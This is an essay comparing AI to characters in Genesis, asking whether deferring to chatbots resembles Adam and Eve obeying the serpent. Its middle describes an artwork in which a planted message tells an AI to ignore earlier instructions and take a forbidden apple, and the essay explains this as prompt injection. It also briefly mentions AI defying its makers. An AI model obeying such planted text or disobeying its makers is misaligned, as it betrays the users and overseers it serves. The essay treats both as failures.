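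The couple's blame carries over to people who obey an AI better than the serpent's blame carries over to the AI itself. God punishes the serpent as well as the couple, but punishing a chatbot would achieve little. Anyone looking for someone else to blame will turn to the people who made it.

### The people behind it

The people who design and run AI are a problem for the comparison, because Genesis 1:28 does not put them under anybody's rule. Lazar argues that, so far, people who deal with a bot are dealing with those who run or designed it. Suppose a budgeting app recommends a loan from the bank that owns the app. A man who takes the loan may be foolish, but he has followed the bank's advice, not taken direction from anything God placed below him. *I can’t believe we’re returning to the garden*, a poem in Boston Review, makes a similar point by contrasting Eve, whom God makes from Adam's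 rib, with AI, which comes "from the rib of commerce".

DeBenedictis says that obeying AI could lead to "techno-feudalism", a term he takes from economists, political theorists and technologists. The owners of a few platforms are the lords, everyone who works on the platforms is a serf, and AI handles the administration. But workers who follow the AI's instructions in such a system are obeying the owners, whereas in this reading of the Fall, humans obeyed the serpent itself.

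A defender of the comparison can point out that most Christians already believe Satan stood behind the serpent, and that Calvin still blamed Adam and Eve for letting an animal lead them. The company behind a chatbot might therefore make the parallel closer. This reply works for the couple's disgrace, because they thought they were listening to an animal. But it doesn't show that an inferior ended up in charge, because any power gained in Eden went to Satan, and any power gained through the chatbot would go to the company.

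A better reply is that companies don't decide most of what their chatbots say. When a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, nobody at the company has chosen the answer. Its engineers trained the system to be helpful, and perhaps to keep her talking, but they couldn't have predicted the reply and might be horrified by it. She isn't following their advice the way the borrower follows the bank's. The less control people have over a system, the less its users submit to those people by following it, so the serpent is a better model for systems that their makers control poorly.

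For systems that a company controls closely, 1 Samuel 8 is a better model than the Fall. The Israelites ask for a king, and God tells the prophet Samuel that they have rejected God as their king. Samuel warns them that a king will take their sons for his army, the best of their fields and a tenth of their grain, but they insist. The king will be an Israelite like them, so obeying him doesn't upset any ranking of creatures, but they freely submit to someone who will profit from it. People who spend their evenings on a feed that a company designed to sell advertising have more in common with the Israelites than with Adam and Eve.

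### No forbidden tree

God told the man not to eat from one tree, but he has not forbidden anyone to ask a machine about matters such as pensions. Paul writes that where there is no law there is no transgression (Romans 4:15). Without the command in Eden, Adam and Eve would not have transgressed by taking the serpent's advice about the fruit.

A defender of the comparison might reply that the blessing in Genesis 1:28 is phrased as a command, so people who give up their rule over creation are disobeying it. But nobody can tell from the verse when a person has given up that rule. A farmer who follows an almanac's planting dates hands over about as much control over his decisions as most people hand to an app, and it would be odd to accuse him of breaking God's law.

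Deuteronomy 18:10-14 is more promising, because it forbids Israel to seek guidance from sources such as diviners, mediums and anyone who consults the dead. King Saul breaks this law when he has a medium call up the dead Samuel to advise him about a battle (1 Samuel 28). He does so after asking God and getting no answer, and some people may ask a chatbot about their lives for the same reason. However, the law concerns people who claim access to hidden powers. A chatbot's answers derive largely from what people have written, so using one is usually more like visiting a library than consulting a medium. The law would apply much more closely if a user asked a chatbot to tell her fortune or to speak as her dead father.

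The comparison works best when the advice conflicts with a command. Suppose a Christian decorator asks a chatbot whether he has to declare a job he did for cash, and it replies that the tax office rarely checks such small amounts. He believes that God forbids him to cheat, but he leaves the job off his return. Like the woman in Eden, he knew the command, was reassured about the consequences, and then acted for himself. Yet he would be just as guilty if his brother-in-law had told him the same thing, because the act is wrong by virtue of the command, and the adviser's low rank at most makes it more embarrassing.

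### Other parts for AI

Writers have also compared AI to other characters in Genesis. In *Rebellious Creation*, Nick Spencer (2025), a senior fellow at the British religious think tank Theos, compares it to Adam and Eve. He had heard Joanna Shields, who has held senior posts at Google and Facebook, worry on the radio that an AI model might decide to do something its makers had not programmed it to do. He thought this was an excellent summary of Genesis, in which a maker produces something good and gives it work and instructions, but the creation becomes overconfident and does something else.

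Spencer's retelling of the Fall has no serpent. Humans take God's place and AI takes the place of Adam and Eve, so this is essentially the autonomy reading with different characters. The AI takes the fruit "for some reason", deep inside what Spencer calls the "Black Box of Eden". He also imagines a cocky young AI demanding proof that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, exists. He doesn't think malign superintelligence is likely, but he wonders whether people would respond to a disobedient creation as graciously as God did, and who would volunteer to "go into the matrix", an allusion to God's becoming human in Christ.

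Hospodářské noviny describes the attack on Hugging Face in the same way, as AI breaking its creators' moral law. Since 2017, the essayist has also toyed with the idea that humans are God's artificial intelligence. In the short story *Reinstalling Eden*, the narrator installs a conscious Eve on a computer, gives her a mate, Adam, and watches them fall in love. The narrator considers this moral decision as serious as having children, because Adam and Eve's feelings are as real as the narrator's own. Humans again take God's role, but here they have to worry about what they owe their creatures.

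In *We created AI and found ourselves back in Eden*, the artist Jānis Kauss (2026) describes an online artwork in which a serpent may tempt an AI. Once a month, the AI enters a simulated garden to collect every fruit except the apple. If it meets the serpent, it reads a message that the ban no longer applies, that it should ignore all earlier instructions about the apple, and that it will truly complete its task only by taking the apple. Security specialists call this prompt injection. An attacker plants text where an AI system will read it, hoping the system will follow that text instead of its real instructions.

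Kauss doesn't argue for the inversion reading, but his example is perhaps its clearest modern illustration. The planted message is part of the AI's surroundings, as the fruit was part of the garden, and the AI should treat it as something to deal with rather than as an order. An AI that obeys it has mistaken an object in its surroundings for its master. Engineers try to prevent this by ranking the sources from which a system may take instructions, a modest version of a created order. The comparison between AI and the serpent fails here because the AI is the one being deceived.

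Others cast AI as the forbidden fruit rather than the serpent. Christianity Today's *A.I. in the Garden of Eden*, a sermon illustration, quotes the columnist Peggy Noonan, who had always noticed that Apple's logo is an apple with a bite taken out. She believes that the people who create and fund AI want, perhaps unconsciously, to be God. Palladium, which links Leo's warning to the serpent's promise of being like God, also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes AI will help extend life until most people now living can live as long as they want. Amodei cautions that this may be biologically impossible, whereas the serpent told the woman outright that she wouldn't die.

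| AI's part | Humans' part | What people should beware of |
|---|---|---|
| The serpent, on the inversion reading | Adam and Eve | Taking direction from something they should govern |
| Adam and Eve (Spencer; Hospodářské noviny) | God | Making something that defies them |
| A conscious Adam and Eve (*Reinstalling Eden*) | God | Failing those they have made |
| Adam, faced with a serpent (Kauss) | God | A planted message that overrides their instructions |
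| The forbidden fruit (Christianity Today) | Adam and Eve | Wanting to be God |
| The promise of being like God (Palladium) | Adam and Eve | Seeking through technology what they should seek through faith |

A critic can fairly say that a story that fits so many different worries about AI supports none of them. Each writer already had a worry and found a place for it in Genesis. The readings also conflict, because God told Adam and Eve to leave the fruit alone but to rule the animals. If AI is the fruit, people should stop building it, but if it is the serpent, they may keep it as long as they stay in charge.

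However, a story can have many uses and still make a point. After King David sleeps with another man's wife and has the husband killed, the prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who takes a poor man's only lamb (2 Samuel 12). David is furious at the rich man, and Nathan says, "You are the man!" Someone else might tell the same story to warn shepherds about theft. It applies to David because, as Nathan knew before telling it, David also took from someone who had far less, which is what makes the rich man's conduct so bad.

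By this test, some ways of casting AI in the story fit better than others. Casting it as the fruit fits badly because God never forbade AI. Spencer's version fits the attack on Hugging Face rather well, since the makers had imposed a ban and their creation broke it, though people are poor stand-ins for God. Kauss says that building AI helped him understand why a creator might need a test, but he also sees that an all-knowing creator would already know the result. Casting AI as the serpent fits when a person lets an AI's word replace a command she accepts or a judgment she ought to make herself. We have to look at her conduct, rather than Genesis, to find out whether she has done that. If she has, the story may help her recognise her mistake, as Nathan's story helped David recognise his.

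### Demonising a tool

A preacher who compares AI to the serpent may mean only that it ranks below people, but much of his congregation will think he means it is the devil. Some Christians already talk this way. Crawford Media Group's *The Divine AI* claims that a new theology of technology is meant to replace biblical theology, and calls this goal "SATANIC". Latham tells of a Christian woman who was alarmed when a chatbot used the past tense for an astrological event that hadn't happened yet. She concluded that she was talking to a being from outside ordinary time, probably a demon. The chatbot more likely got the date wrong, and Latham argues that AI is neither demon nor deity.

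Such language can do practical harm. Jaron Lanier, a technologist known for his criticism of social media, told UnHerd that how people characterise the technology can affect their ability to handle it. Someone who thinks a demon is answering her will probably pray or switch the machine off. She is less likely to check the date, or to ask which company trained the system and what that company wanted.

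Demonising AI also leaves out the Christian case in its favour. In *Logos-Like Machines*, an article in the Catholic publication Crisis Magazine, Primeau (2026) argues that Christians should expect AI to emerge and receive it as a good thing, "in theory, at least". He starts from the image of God, which for him includes a rational soul with its intelligence and freedom. In his account, the *Logos*, the divine reason that Christians identify with Christ, shines in the human mind, and people are to display its splendour by governing and cultivating the world. As the Creator's offspring, they also create, and some of their inventions imitate and extend nature, as a camera does the eye. Primeau counts the human intellect among the noblest things God made, so he thinks it natural that people have long tried to imitate it. With AI, he writes, they have achieved a "superficially convincing imitation".

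Primeau understands why some Christians see this imitation as blasphemy. He grants that inventors often act from the same pride that ruined humanity, and that Genesis traces metalworking to Cain's descendants. He also thinks many of AI's champions are captivated by transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits. Josh Daws, whom DeBenedictis quotes, is more optimistic. He says the church has lost cultural ground for 50 years but that with AI it now has "the keys to the factory".

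Primeau's argument is a useful corrective because he appeals to much the same human calling as the inversion reading does. But he is defending the making of AI. Unlike a camera, a chatbot will give its user an opinion on whether to marry someone if asked. Someone could accept everything Primeau says about human creativity and still think that people rely too heavily on AI.

The inversion reading doesn't have to demonise AI. God saw that the animals were good (Genesis 1:25), and Adam and Eve were at fault for how they treated one of them. People who accept the reading should therefore examine the user's conduct rather than look for evil in the machine. The word "serpent" makes this hard to get across. DeBenedictis plainly denies that AI is the devil, yet one of his readers still expected a possessed machine. Crawford Media Group also complains that people are surrendering judgment and moral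 accountability that God never meant them to give up. That complaint is close to the inversion reading's claim, though the capital letters make it less persuasive. Defenders of the reading would lose little by omitting the serpent.

### Readers who reject Genesis

An atheist has no reason to believe that God put humans in charge of the animals. The speaker of the Boston Review poem says that the god of Genesis "was of us", with all our damage and contradictions. If so, people gave themselves dominion. Evolutionary biology offers no other basis for it, since it explains how species are related, not which of them should rule. To someone who thinks this way, the charge that Adam and Eve followed an inferior relies on a ranking that people invented.

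Such readers can still find a use for the story. In his essay for The Freethinker, a British secularist magazine, Kauss writes that he believed in God as a child but always found the tale of Adam and Eve a little illogical. He turns its plot into a test that an AI can pass or fail, without asking anyone to accept the story as Scripture. The recorded results are equally informative whether or not Adam existed.

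The warning about deference doesn't depend on belief in God. Dmitrijs Kravcenko, in an opinion article for the Stockholm School of Economics in Riga, draws on Günther Anders, a twentieth-century German philosopher who thought people had begun to feel ashamed in front of their own machines. Kravcenko says that people readily treat language models as authorities on what is true because the models seem to resemble them. He calls it an "inversion of agency" when people build machines that exceed their understanding and then conclude that they themselves are the weak link in the system they created.

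This is close to the inversion reading in substance as well as in name, because people lower themselves before something that was supposed to serve them. But Adam and Eve hide in shame after they have eaten, whereas the people Anders describes feel ashamed first and defer because of it. Kravcenko also needs some way to distinguish misplaced shame from an accurate opinion of oneself. A doctor who misses more tumours than the software really is worse at reading those scans. But a father who has a chatbot write his wedding speech because his own is clumsy has misjudged the situation, since the guests want to hear from him.

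A post on the University of Vienna's RaT Blog draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that when AI takes over judgments and decisions, it may destroy people's capacity for thinking, which they need to tell truth from lies. Unlike a claim about the created order, this prediction could be shown to be false. Researchers could give people AI advice for a year, take it away, and see whether they judged worse than a similar group who had gone without it.

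An unbeliever can also accept part of Ansell's account of idolatry, namely that someone who lets a single source settle every question has nothing left to correct it with, whether or not that source has displaced God.

Unbelievers will find it harder to replace the religious reason for humans to stay in charge. Authority that God assigned to humans doesn't pass to a cleverer machine, but a secular writer who bases human authority on intelligence may have to give it up to a machine that has more. The usual alternative is that adults have a right to run their own lives, even if somebody else would run them better. This is a good principle, and it protects people from a clever machine about as well as dominion does. But it makes each person the judge of what is good for him, which is what Adam and Eve wanted when they took the fruit, on the autonomy reading.
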